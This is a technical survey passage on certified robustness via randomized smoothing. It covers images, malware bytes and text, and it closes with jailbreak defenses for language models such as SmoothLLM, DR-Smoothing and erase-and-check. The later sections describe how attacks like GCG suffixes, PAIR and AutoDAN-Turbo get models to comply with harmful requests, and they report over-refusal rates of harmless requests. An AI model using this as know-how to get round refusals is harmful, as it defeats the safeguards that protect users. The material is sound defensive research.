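Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, report some of the highest recent figures. They start from the denoiser's mistakes. If $e$ is the noise in a copy and $\hat e$ is the diffusion model's estimate of it, the denoised image is

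$$x + \sigma\,(e - \hat e).$$

After denoising, the classifier receives the original image plus the denoiser's error, multiplied by the noise level. Carlini and colleagues trained classifiers on random examples of such images. Hedayatnia and colleagues instead change a random noise sample in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss and train on the denoised result, so the classifier trains on the denoiser's most harmful errors. Certification still uses ordinary Gaussian noise and the ordinary proof.

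The table shows their results on ImageNet for three versions of the classifier, all with the same diffusion model.

| Training of the classifier | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 54% | 40% | 13% |
| Random denoised images | 68% | 59% | 49% | 22% |
| Hard denoised images | 74% | 64% | 56% | 29% |

The gains are steady across the radii, but the test used only 100 photographs. The margin of error on the 74 percent is therefore about nine points either way, so it is not clearly better than the 71.1 percent from 2022. The 56 percent at radius 1.5 is more striking, because with $\sigma = 0.5$, a photograph gets that radius only if the correct class wins the vote on at least 9,997 of its 10,000 copies.

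The following table puts the main figures side by side. Sizes are in millions of parameters, for the classifier and then the denoiser.

| Source | Dataset | Radius | $\sigma$ | Certified accuracy | Size | Extra data | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.25 | 71.1% | 305 + 552 | Yes | 1,000 |
| Carlini and colleagues | ImageNet | 1.0 | 0.5 | 54.3% | 305 + 552 | Yes | 1,000 |
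| Hedayatnia and colleagues | ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.5 | 74% | 87 + 552 | Not specified | 100 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | ImageNet | 1.0 | 0.5 | 64% | 87 + 552 | Not specified | 100 |
| Carlini and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 65.5% | 87 + 50 | Yes | 10,000 |
| Carlini and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 36.4% | 36 + 50 | No | 10,000 |

On CIFAR-10, Hedayatnia and colleagues combined the 50-million-parameter denoiser with a ResNet-110, the same kind of classifier Cohen and colleagues used. They certified 62.8 percent of 500 images at radius 0.5, slightly below the best result from 2022, and 46.6 percent at radius 1.0, about ten points above it.

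Some higher figures do not belong in this comparison. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (Fu and Wang, 2024) drops the denoiser and adapts a large pretrained network to noise by training a small number of added parameters, as few as 81,000 for a network of 87 million. This takes little computation and avoids running a diffusion model on every noisy copy. The paper reports a certified accuracy of 98.2 percent on CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.25$, but its table lists its own results by noise level next to other methods' results by radius. The figure is also higher than the paper's clean accuracy of 97.0 percent, although no classifier can certify more correct predictions than it makes. It is probably accuracy at or near radius zero. On ImageNet, the paper reports that the diffusion denoiser did better.

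Lin and colleagues reported in 2026 that they certified 81 percent of CIFAR-10 images at an L1 distance of 3.0 (the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates). The best earlier method in their comparison certified 29.2 percent. The 81 percent figure relies on the same linear approximation as their L2 results, so it is not a proven certificate either.

### Better base classifiers and better proofs

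The rise on ImageNet from 49 percent in 2019 to 71 percent in 2022 came entirely from better base classifiers. Cohen and colleagues had already proved that their radius was the largest the vote shares allow, so later researchers could certify a larger one only by raising the vote shares, choosing a better noise level, or using more information about the classifier. Hedayatnia and colleagues also relied on the 2019 formula for their results.

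New proofs have so far mostly added flexibility. Dual Randomized Smoothing, for example, lets one classifier cover a wider range of radii. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) lets the diffusion model use the input again during denoising. The denoiser receives more than one noisy copy, so the standard proof no longer applies, and the method uses differential privacy to limit the total information the model receives about the input. In a test on 250 ImageNet photographs with noise levels from 1.0 to 2.0, one version had the highest clean accuracy of the methods compared. But the extra denoising steps add randomness, which makes the votes less consistent. Taking a majority over five runs for each vote raised certified accuracy and lowered clean accuracy.

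## Deleting pixels or bytes instead of adding noise

Gaussian certificates only cover changes up to a limited total size, so they allow large changes to very few pixels. But an attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign can change hundreds of pixels by any amount. To certify against such changes, $T$ can delete most of the input, so that many of the corrupted copies contain nothing the attacker touched.

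### Keeping a few random pixels

*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) describes randomized ablation, which keeps $k$ of an image's $d$ pixels, chosen at random, and replaces the rest with a special value that means "no information". The base classifier $f$ is trained on these images and casts one vote for each ablated copy of the input.

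Suppose an attacker changes $r$ pixels. If $T$ keeps none of them, the copies of $x$ and $x'$ are identical and $f$ votes the same way on both. The attacker can therefore influence only the copies that keep at least one changed pixel. Of the $\binom{d}{k}$ ways to choose the kept pixels, $\binom{d-r}{k}$ avoid all the changed ones, so the probability of keeping a changed pixel is

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{d-r}{k}}{\binom{d}{k}}.$$

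No vote share can change by more than $\Delta$. A class with a share above $\tfrac12 + \Delta$ at $x$ therefore still has a majority at $x'$. (This $\Delta$ is also the total variation distance between $T(x)$ and $T(x')$.)

An MNIST image has $d = 784$ pixels. With $k = 45$ and $r = 8$, most of the factors in the fraction cancel and

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{739}{784}\times\frac{738}{783}\times\cdots\times\frac{732}{777} \approx 0.38.$$

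A class with more than 88 percent of the votes therefore keeps its majority whichever eight pixels the attacker changes. The formula does not depend on how much each pixel changes, so the certificate is for L0 distance. Levine and Feizi count a changed colour pixel as one change, even if all three of its values change.

Choosing $k$ involves a tradeoff like the one for the noise level. Keeping more pixels makes $f$ more accurate but also makes it more likely that a changed pixel is among them. At $k = 45$, even a unanimous vote certifies at most 11 changed pixels, and at $k = 100$ at most 5. The last column of the results table gives the largest number of changed pixels for which the classifier was right and certified on at least half of the test images.

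| Dataset | Pixels kept | Accuracy | Median certified change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 of 784 | 90.3% | 3 pixels |
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 96.7% | 8 pixels |
| MNIST | 100 of 784 | 98.8% | 4 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 78.3% | 7 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 of 1,024 | 85.2% | 4 pixels |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.0% | 16 pixels |
| ImageNet | 2,000 of 50,176 | 62.5% | 11 pixels |

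Without smoothing, the same kinds of network reached about 93 percent on CIFAR-10 and 76 percent on ImageNet. The sampling followed CERTIFY, with 10,000 copies to estimate the vote share and a failure probability of 5 percent per image, much higher than the usual 0.1 percent.

Among the ImageNet photographs certified for the correct class at $k = 1{,}000$, the median certificate was 33 pixels. Even a unanimous vote could certify at most 34 pixels, so for many photographs the formula rather than the network limited the certificate.

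It matters that $f$ can identify which pixels are missing. In 2019, Lee and colleagues proposed a similar method that replaces pixels with random values instead of a special one, so the network cannot distinguish original pixels from random ones. Its median certificates were 4 pixels on MNIST and 1 on ImageNet, where each colour value counted as a separate pixel. Levine and Feizi calculated that, when both methods need the same vote share to certify one pixel, a corrupted ImageNet-sized image retains about 116,000 bits of information under deletion and about 51,000 under random replacement.

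Levine and Feizi also attacked their MNIST classifier. The attack needed to change a median of 31 pixels to cause an error or an abstention, compared with 22 for the best earlier defense and 9 for an ordinary network. The true median of the smallest number of pixels an attacker must change therefore lies between the certified median of 8 and 31.

### Bands of columns against patches

An adversarial patch is a small region, usually a square, in which the attacker can set every pixel to any value. It is a simple model of a sticker. Randomized ablation handles patches badly because a patch contains many pixels. A 5 by 5 patch on an MNIST image gives $\Delta \approx 0.78$ at $k = 45$, so even a unanimous vote cannot certify the image.

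But the attacked pixels are all next to each other, so the defender can benefit from keeping adjacent pixels too. In an 8 by 8 pixel image with a 3 by 3 patch, four randomly chosen pixels include part of the patch 46 percent of the time, compared with only 25 percent for a 2 by 2 block at a random position.

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) got its best results with vertical bands. For each vote, $f$ classifies the image with only one band of $s$ adjacent columns visible. A band can start at any column and wraps around the edge, so an image $w$ columns wide has only $w$ bands. The program runs $f$ on all of them and counts the votes exactly. Randomized ablation on MNIST would need about $4 \times 10^{73}$ runs for an exact count.

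If a patch covers $m$ columns, starting at column $i$, a band touches it when the band starts anywhere from column $i - s + 1$ to column $i + m - 1$. That makes

$$m + s - 1$$

bands. For a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 columns wide, a patch with $m = 5$ and bands with $s = 4$, the patch touches 8 of the 32 bands. In the worst case, the attacker turns 8 votes for the winner into votes for the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 16. The prediction is therefore safe if the winner leads by more than 16 votes, for example by 25 to 7. A lead of exactly 16 is enough only if the winner also wins ties.

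The certificate covers more than the square patch. Whether a band overlaps a patch depends only on the patch's columns, so the attacker could change all 160 pixels in five adjacent columns without changing the prediction.

Exact counting gives a certificate with no failure probability and takes 32 runs instead of the 10,000 to 100,000 used in random sampling. In a test on CIFAR-10, it raised certified accuracy to 57.4 percent, from 50.4 percent for the same method with sampled bands. The base classifier can also abstain on a band with no useful content or vote for several classes at once, since the proof only requires that each band change each class's count by at most one. Allowing this more than doubled certified accuracy on MNIST, where many bands are entirely black, but made little difference on CIFAR-10.

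The table compares the results with those of the first certified patch defense, by Chiang and colleagues, which bounds the values inside the network layer by layer.

| Dataset and patch | Bands: certified | Bands: clean | Chiang and colleagues: certified | Chiang and colleagues: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 × 5 | 52.4% | 96.5% | 60.4% | 92.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 5 | 57.6% | 83.8% | 30.3% | 47.8% |
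| ImageNet, 42 × 42 | 13.9% | 44.6% | – | – |

### Better patch certificates

The low ImageNet figure came mostly from the base classifier, which has to recognize a photograph from a narrow strip. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) kept the voting rule but changed the network to a vision transformer, which cuts an image into small squares and lets every square exchange information with every other one. It can skip the squares that $T$ has deleted, which makes it faster. The table shows results on ImageNet for a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, or 2 percent of the image.

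| Base classifier | Band width | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time for 1,024 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 19 | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 s |
| Small transformer | 19 | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14.0 s |
| Larger transformer | 19 | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 s |
| Larger transformer | 37 | 73.2% | 38.2% | 58.7 s |
| Larger transformer, every tenth band | 19 | 68.3% | 36.9% | 3.2 s |

The small transformer is about the size of the ResNet-50, so the 13-point gain between them comes from the type of network. Wider bands make the certificate harder to obtain. At width 37 the patch touches 68 of the 224 bands instead of 50, so the winning class needs a lead of more than 136 votes instead of 100. The higher accuracy on each band offset this almost exactly.

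*Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) divides the leading certified patch defenses into this kind of voting and masking. A masking defense hides a small region of the image and shows the network the rest. PatchCleanser, the best-known example, tries masks at enough positions that at least one covers the whole patch. If the network's predictions disagree, it applies a second round of masks to choose between them. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), PatchCleanser certifies 62.1 percent of ImageNet photographs against a patch covering 2 percent of the image, and its accuracy on clean images is 83.9 percent.

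Masking is more accurate because the network receives most of the image. However, the user has to choose masks large enough for the expected patch. With band voting, a single count of the votes gives a certificate for every patch width at which the winning class's lead is large enough. PatchCleanser also does not average votes, so it is not a form of randomized smoothing.

Later work has improved both kinds. *CertMask* (2025) reports 75.5 percent robust accuracy against a 2 percent patch, while the best earlier transformer-based defense in its comparison reached 64.9 percent. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) still uses bands of 19 columns and certifies that the correct class stays among the top few predictions.

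Masking depends on suitable training as much as Gaussian smoothing does. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied PatchCleanser to two normally trained classifiers of German traffic signs and certified only 1.7 and 4.8 percent of the images. Training on masked images raised these figures to 53.5 and 60.0 percent and lowered clean accuracy with the defense by 0.6 and 2.4 points.

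### Deleting bytes from programs

All the certificates so far apply only if the input keeps its length and every part stays in its place. An attacker who edits a computer file can break both conditions. Inserting one byte at the start of a program shifts every later byte by one, so nearly every position can hold a new value and the L0 distance can be as large as the file's length. A better measure here is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another.

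*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) certifies robustness within an edit distance. It deletes each byte independently with probability $q$ and joins the remaining bytes, so the base classifier receives a much shorter file with no marks where bytes were deleted. Although the random corruption $T$ only deletes bytes, the certificate covers deletions, insertions and substitutions. The argument is simplest for one kind of edit at a time. Here, $p_A$ is the winning class's vote share on the original file.

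- Substitutions: if the attacker replaces $r$ bytes, $T$ deletes all of them with probability $q^r$. The shortened versions of the two files then have the same distribution. The winner's share at $x'$ is therefore at least $p_A - (1 - q^r)$.
- Insertions: if the attacker inserts $r$ bytes, $T$ removes them all with probability $q^r$, and what remains is a randomly shortened copy of the original. The share is at least $q^r p_A$.
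- Deletions: if the attacker deletes $r$ bytes, $T$ would have deleted the same bytes from the original with probability $q^r$. The share is at least $1 - (1 - p_A)/q^r$.

For mixed edits, the proof compares both files with their longest common subsequence, the longest sequence that deletions can produce from either one. Substitutions turn out to be the worst case, so their bound covers every mixture of $r$ edits. With two classes, the prediction is safe for every whole number

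$$r \le \frac{\ln(1.5 - p_A)}{\ln q}.$$

For example, if $q = 0.995$ and the winner has 98 percent of the votes, the certificate covers 130 edits of any kind. The separate bounds cover 134 insertions or 642 deletions.

### The malware experiment

Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del on MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of a Windows program and classifies it as malicious or benign. They trained it on randomly shortened files. For each test file, they used 1,000 shortened copies for the prediction and 4,000 for the certificate, with a failure probability of 5 percent. The first dataset, Sleipnir2, had about 13,900 test files, half of them malicious. The second, VTFeed, had about 27,800 files from a commercial service that collects suspicious programs.

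| Dataset | Bytes deleted | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | None | 98.9% | – |
| Sleipnir2 | 97% | 97.4% | 22 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |
| VTFeed | None | 98.9% | – |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 bytes |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 bytes |

At a deletion rate of 99.5 percent, the classifier labeled 91 percent of the Sleipnir2 files correctly with a certified radius of at least 128 bytes. The median certified radius was 137 bytes, almost the maximum of 138 that a unanimous vote certifies at that rate.

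Surprisingly, a network can classify a program from 0.5 percent of its bytes. Huang and colleagues suggest that the task may be easy on these datasets because some signals, such as file size or the frequency of certain bytes, survive deletion. Deleting 99 percent of the bytes lowered accuracy by 12 points on VTFeed but by less than one point on Sleipnir2, so the Sleipnir2 figures may be too optimistic for programs in everyday circulation.

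A malware detector mainly needs to resist changes that make a malicious file look harmless, since few attackers want the reverse. RS-Del can account for this by lowering the share of votes needed to label a file malicious. With that share set at 5 percent, the median radius rose from 137 to 578 bytes for malicious files and fell from 137 to 10 for benign ones. Huang and colleagues also adjusted the base classifier to keep false alarms at 0.5 percent, and the detector still missed about 7 percent of malicious files.

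These radii are small compared with the strongest attacks. Two attacks that edit only file headers change medians of 17 and 58 bytes, within the range of many certificates, but they succeeded less than 1 percent of the time even against the undefended network. The other three attacks change about 17 kilobytes, 35 kilobytes and 2 megabytes. At a deletion rate of 97 percent, RS-Del had mixed results against them. When the attacker knew the network's internals, RS-Del lowered the success rate of an attack that moves pieces of code from 74 to 57 percent on Sleipnir2. For an attack that overwrites unused bytes, the success rate rose from 58 to 85 percent on Sleipnir2 but fell from 96 to 44 percent on VTFeed.

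Huang and colleagues also compared RS-Del with randomized ablation for substitutions only. When both methods removed the same share of bytes, RS-Del had higher certified accuracy at every radius. The two methods' formulas give almost the same radius for the same vote share, so the likely reason is that the network learns more easily from a short file than from a long one that is mostly blank. RS-Del also trained about five times faster per pass through the data.

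### Text and newer malware detectors

*CERT-ED* (2024) extended the RS-Del certificate to text classifiers with more than two classes. Here $T$ deletes tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model takes as input. A single deletion rate suits texts of similar length, because a long review can lose a larger share of its words than a short one and still be clear.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore raises the deletion rate with length, so that long and very long texts keep roughly the same number of tokens. As with Gaussian noise, a corruption that depends on the input needs a new proof, because the attacker can change the rate by adding or removing tokens. But $r$ edits can change the length by at most $r$, so the program can check every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions, using the correct rate for each resulting length.

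On four tasks, including spam detection and film reviews, AdaptDel and a tuned version of it raised the average certified radius by more than 50 percent on average, while clean accuracy fell by at most 2 percent. The median number of texts that a certificate covers rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a text of a few hundred tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, each additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts by roughly a million, so this increase corresponds to about five more edits.

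Edit distance also ignores meaning. The RS-Del paper points out that "He likes cat" and "He hates cat" differ by one word. If a sentiment classifier has a certificate of radius 1 for the first sentence, it must give the second the same label, so it is wrong about one of them.

Work on malware has continued with other choices of $T$. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) combines deletion with noise, but applies both to features extracted from a program instead of its raw bytes. It also lists DRSM, a 2023 method that votes over separate windows of a file, much as the patch defense votes over bands. DRSM certifies changes to one contiguous stretch of bytes, but Huang and colleagues object that many published attacks change bytes in more than one stretch.

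### The same change under four corruptions

The choice of $T$ determines which changes leave enough overlap for a proof. The table shows this for a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1, such as an MNIST image. Each entry is the total variation distance between the distributions of corrupted copies before and after the change. The entries for random deletion are upper bounds from the RS-Del argument. A certificate based on this distance requires it to be below 0.5, even when the vote is unanimous.

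| Change | Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 45 random pixels | Bands of 2 columns | Random deletion, 94.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every number moves by 1/255 | 0.09 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 8 scattered pixels go from black to white | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| A 5 × 5 patch goes from black to white | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| A new first number pushes the rest along, and the last drops out | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 0.06 |

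The second row assumes that the eight pixels are in non-adjacent columns of the image, and the last row assumes that neighbouring numbers differ by at least 0.2. Each of the four changes can be certified with at least one corruption, but no single corruption works for all of them. Gaussian noise hides a faint change to every number, but the three kinds of deletion can't, because every number they keep has changed. Deletion works better when the change leaves most of the input untouched.

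A defender therefore has to decide which kinds of changes to defend against before choosing $T$, and a defense against one kind may not work against another. Levine and Feizi tested their CIFAR-10 patch defense against an attack that makes small changes to every pixel, for which it has no certificate. The defense was somewhat less accurate under that attack than an undefended network.

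## Smoothing the prompts of language models

RS-Del and CERT-ED certify classifiers. A chatbot returns text instead of a label, so it is less clear what its certificate should cover. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway. In 2023, Zou and colleagues published GCG, an automatic attack that adds a suffix to a harmful request. It searches for a suffix that makes the model start its answer with a phrase such as "Sure, here is", and the result usually looks like gibberish.

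Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that these suffixes are fragile. Randomly changing a tenth of a suffix's characters could lower the attack's success rate to below 1 percent. Their defense, also called SmoothLLM, relies on this fragility.

### How SmoothLLM works

1. Make $n$ copies of the prompt, usually at most 20, and change a fixed share of the characters in each at random.
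2. Run the language model on every copy and collect the answers.
3. Use a judge, which can be a list of phrases or another model, to decide whether each answer complies with a harmful request.
4. If more than half of the answers comply, return one of those at random. Otherwise, return one of the others.

Step 1 is the randomization operation $T$. The language model and the judge together form the base classifier $f$, which labels a prompt "jailbroken" or "safe". The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the more likely label, so this is hard smoothing with two classes.

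Randomized smoothing applies only loosely to language models because the user receives text, not a label. The vote only determines which group of answers the reply comes from, and the reply answers a corrupted copy of the prompt. The label "safe" covers refusals, good answers to harmless questions and nonsense, so even a perfect certificate for the vote would not guarantee a useful answer.

The vote also depends on the judge correctly deciding whether each reply is a jailbreak. When Robey and colleagues changed 20 percent of the characters, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words and symbols, and several common judges count that reply as a jailbreak.

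### The guarantee and its condition

The guarantee of Robey and colleagues assumes that the suffix is "$k$-unstable", which means that the jailbreak fails exactly when at least $k$ characters of the suffix have changed. Suppose the prompt has $m$ characters, $s$ of them in the suffix, and $T$ replaces $c$ characters chosen at random. The probability that a copy is safe is then the probability that at least $k$ of the replaced characters are in the suffix:

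$$p = \sum_{i=k}^{\min(c,s)} \frac{\binom{s}{i}\binom{m-s}{c-i}}{\binom{m}{c}}.$$

(The original paper prints $\binom{c}{i}$ instead of $\binom{s}{i}$, apparently by mistake.) SmoothLLM returns a safe answer if at least half of the copies are safe, which has probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil n/2\rceil}^{n}\binom{n}{t}\,p^t(1-p)^{n-t}.$$

For the attacks on Llama 2, an open model from 2023, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Replacing a tenth of the prompt means replacing 16 characters. If $k = 8$, the formula gives $p \approx 0.79$, or 0.78 after allowing for the 1 in 100 chance that a new character is the same as the old one. With three copies, the probability of a safe answer is

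$$3 \times 0.78^2 \times 0.22 + 0.78^3 \approx 0.88.$$

The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of copies and for a slightly sturdier suffix.

| Copies | $k = 8$, $p = 0.78$ | $k = 10$, $p = 0.39$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 39% |
| 2 | 95% | 63% |
| 3 | 88% | 34% |
| 10 | 99% | 34% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 2% |

Two copies do better than three because a tie counts as safe. Apart from ties, adding copies makes the vote more likely to match the more probable outcome for a single copy, so it helps if $p$ is above one half and eventually hurts if $p$ is below it.

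The Gaussian guarantee holds for any $f$ and depends only on a vote share that the user can measure. SmoothLLM's guarantee depends on how one model reacts to one attack string, which nobody can check before an attacker has written the string.

An example shows why the assumption is necessary. Suppose a model complies whenever a certain character stands at a certain position. If the prompt lacks that character, changing 10 percent of the characters at random puts it there in 0.1 percent of copies, so 99.9 percent of the votes are "safe". Once the attacker types the character, 90 percent of the copies keep it, and the majority vote is no longer "safe". With this much noise, a proof that holds for any $f$ could guarantee the result against a single changed character only if more than 99.9 percent of the votes were "safe", and 20 copies are too few to establish that.

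### The results from 2023

GCG succeeded 98 percent of the time against Vicuna, another open model, and 51 percent of the time against Llama 2. SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1 percent with random replacements and more than six copies. Even with two copies, the rates fell to about 14 percent for Vicuna and 3 percent for Llama 2.

The defense helped less against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary English. PAIR's success rate fell by about half on Vicuna and GPT-4. Its prompts work through their meaning, which a few typing errors usually don't change.

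SmoothLLM also made the models less accurate. On questions about everyday physics, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7 to 70.3 percent when SmoothLLM used 20 copies of each prompt and changed 5 percent of the characters in each copy. Robey and colleagues reported that a variant avoids most of this loss by answering the unaltered prompt whenever the vote is "safe". As they describe it, though, the variant would also answer an attacked prompt unaltered, so it is unclear why it remained robust.

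Robey and colleagues found that attacks adapted to SmoothLLM were no stronger than ordinary ones, but later adaptive attacks did reduce its protection somewhat.

### A more realistic assumption

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether attacks really stop working after $k$ changes. They changed more and more characters in GCG and PAIR prompts for Llama 2 and Vicuna. The success rate fell roughly exponentially and levelled off above zero. For one kind of change on Llama 2, it was about

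$$0.292\,e^{-0.376\,k} + 0.013.$$

They therefore assume only that, once at least $k$ characters have changed, the jailbreak succeeds with probability at most $\epsilon$. This multiplies the earlier formula for $p$ by $1 - \epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the fitted curve gives $k = 6$. Then $p$ is at least about 0.93 for a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and a tenth of the characters replaced. Kumarappan and Mehrotra recommend ten copies for a 95 percent chance of a safe answer, although two are enough by their formula.

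The new assumption fits the data better, but the fitted curve is an average over many attack prompts, while the voting formula requires the probability for each prompt. For example, an average success rate of 5 percent could mean that 5 percent of suffixes survive every change and the rest always fail. Using more copies would then give no protection against the suffixes that survive. The guarantee also still depends on known attacks. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who does not adapt to the defense, and they note that the curve may not carry over to other models.

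### Repairing or hiding the text

Random typing errors make a prompt unlike the text a model learned from, just as Gaussian noise makes a photograph unlike a classifier's training images. In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) adapt denoised smoothing to prompts. Their method, DR-Smoothing, randomly changes characters or words in copies of the prompt, then repairs each copy, for instance by correcting its spelling, paraphrasing it or translating it. If most copies get an answer instead of a refusal, the model answers the original prompt.

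The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. SemanticSmooth, an earlier method, paraphrases the text without first damaging it. AutoDAN-Turbo is an attack that combines several jailbreak strategies. The last column shows accuracy on harmless prompts with precise instructions, such as writing only in lowercase.

| Defense | GCG succeeds | PAIR succeeds | AutoDAN-Turbo succeeds | Instructions followed |
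|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4% | 32% | 60% | 61.6% |
| SmoothLLM | 12.0% | 24% | 53% | 31.3% |
| SemanticSmooth | 2.4% | 14% | 46% | 56.2% |
| DR-Smoothing | 1.0% | 10% | 38% | 58.0% |

SmoothLLM halved this model's accuracy and gave little protection. Paraphrasing preserved much more accuracy and protected the model much better, but AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeded more than a third of the time against the best method.

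The word "guaranteed" in the paper's title refers to a condition on single copies. To be safe with probability $1 - \epsilon$, each copy must lead to a refusal with probability at least

$$\frac12 + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\epsilon)}{2n}}.$$

For ten copies and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the required refusal rate is about 0.89. The exact voting formula gives only about 0.70, although the paper calls its bound tight. In either case, the theorem assumes a high refusal rate, and it is hard to determine whether the rate stays high under a new attack.

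In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) hide random tokens from the model instead of changing characters, and fine-tune the model to recognize harmful requests from the remaining tokens. On Llama 3, the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2 to 1.2 percent. The model kept 94.1 percent of its usefulness on harmless prompts, compared with 74.3 percent when characters were changed.

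This method is randomized ablation applied to text, so a valid certificate is possible, but the paper's condition is too weak. If $\Delta$ is the probability that at least one changed token stays visible, the winner's lead must exceed $2\Delta$. Cheng and colleagues require only that it exceed $2\Delta - 1$. With $\Delta = 0.5$, a vote of 60 to 40 percent meets their condition, even though an attacker could change half the votes. The paper's certified radii are therefore unproven.

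Erase-and-check, another defense from 2023, deletes tokens systematically and does not vote. In its simplest form, it removes tokens one at a time from the end of the prompt, up to a fixed number, and runs a safety filter on every shortened version. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker's suffix is no longer than the limit, one version is the harmful request alone, so the attack fails whenever the filter flags that request. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defenses, counts this as a guarantee with a precise, checkable condition, and lists certified accuracies of 92 and 99 percent for two filters.

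### Newer models and the cost

*SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defenses, tested SmoothLLM on Llama-3.1-8B against nine attacks. The attacks' success rates ranged from 0 to 60 percent and averaged 20 percent. In a separate test that mixed harmful and harmless requests, SmoothLLM lowered overall accuracy from 94.4 to 90.7 percent and raised the share of harmless requests that the model wrongly refused from 8 to 10 percent. That share was 46.8 percent with erase-and-check and 33.2 percent with plain paraphrasing.

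SmoothLLM's loss is much smaller here than on Qwen2.5, probably because a model can more easily tell whether a misspelled request is harmful than follow exact instructions in it. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are both small models from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about the much larger models in use in 2026.

The model must answer each corrupted copy of the prompt separately. In the DR-Smoothing experiments, one answer took 0.7 seconds and a vote over ten copies took 7.7 seconds. Using two copies took 1.6 seconds and kept the GCG attack's success rate at or below 1 percent on Llama 2. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) estimates that a certificate of the usual kind takes tens to hundreds of thousands of samples per input, which is impractical for large generative models. At 0.7 seconds each, 100,000 answers would take about 19 hours.

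### A certificate for any safety detector

Certifying a safety detector, which reads a prompt and returns a score for how harmful it is, avoids most of these problems. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) averages the detector's score over randomly corrupted versions of the prompt. If the average stays above a threshold after every allowed change, the smoothed detector keeps flagging the prompt. The averaged score fits the definition of $g$ exactly, and the proof holds for any detector.

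One version of $T$ hides each token independently with a fixed probability. As with replaced bytes in RS-Del, if that probability is 0.9, an attacker who replaces two tokens can lower the average score by at most $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. For six tokens the limit is 0.47. Another version replaces tokens with random ones, and Chen and colleagues prove that it certifies at least as many changes as hiding tokens does for the same average score.

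Chen and colleagues used random replacement to certify a detector based on GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 replaced tokens on a standard set of harmful requests. A detector based on Llama-3-8B reached 6.41 tokens when the attacker could change only a region at the end of the prompt. They also explain how to certify a chatbot's answers by including a judge in $f$, as SmoothLLM does, but they expect useful certificates of this kind to be difficult to obtain in practice.

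### The NIST proof

In June 2026, NIST announced a proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters that decide which prompts an AI system accepts. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which states that any finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproven.

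The proof starts from a policy that forbids infinitely many prompts. For a forbidden prompt $x$ and a length $L$, it considers the statement "every program that outputs $x$ is longer than $L$". Only finitely many programs have length $L$ or less, so the statement is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts. If a checker could verify one of these true statements, a program could search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first $x$ for which the checker accepts a proof. This program consists of a fixed part and the number $L$, which takes about $\log_2 L$ bits to store, so for large $L$ the program is shorter than $L$. But it outputs $x$, which contradicts the statement that the checker verified.

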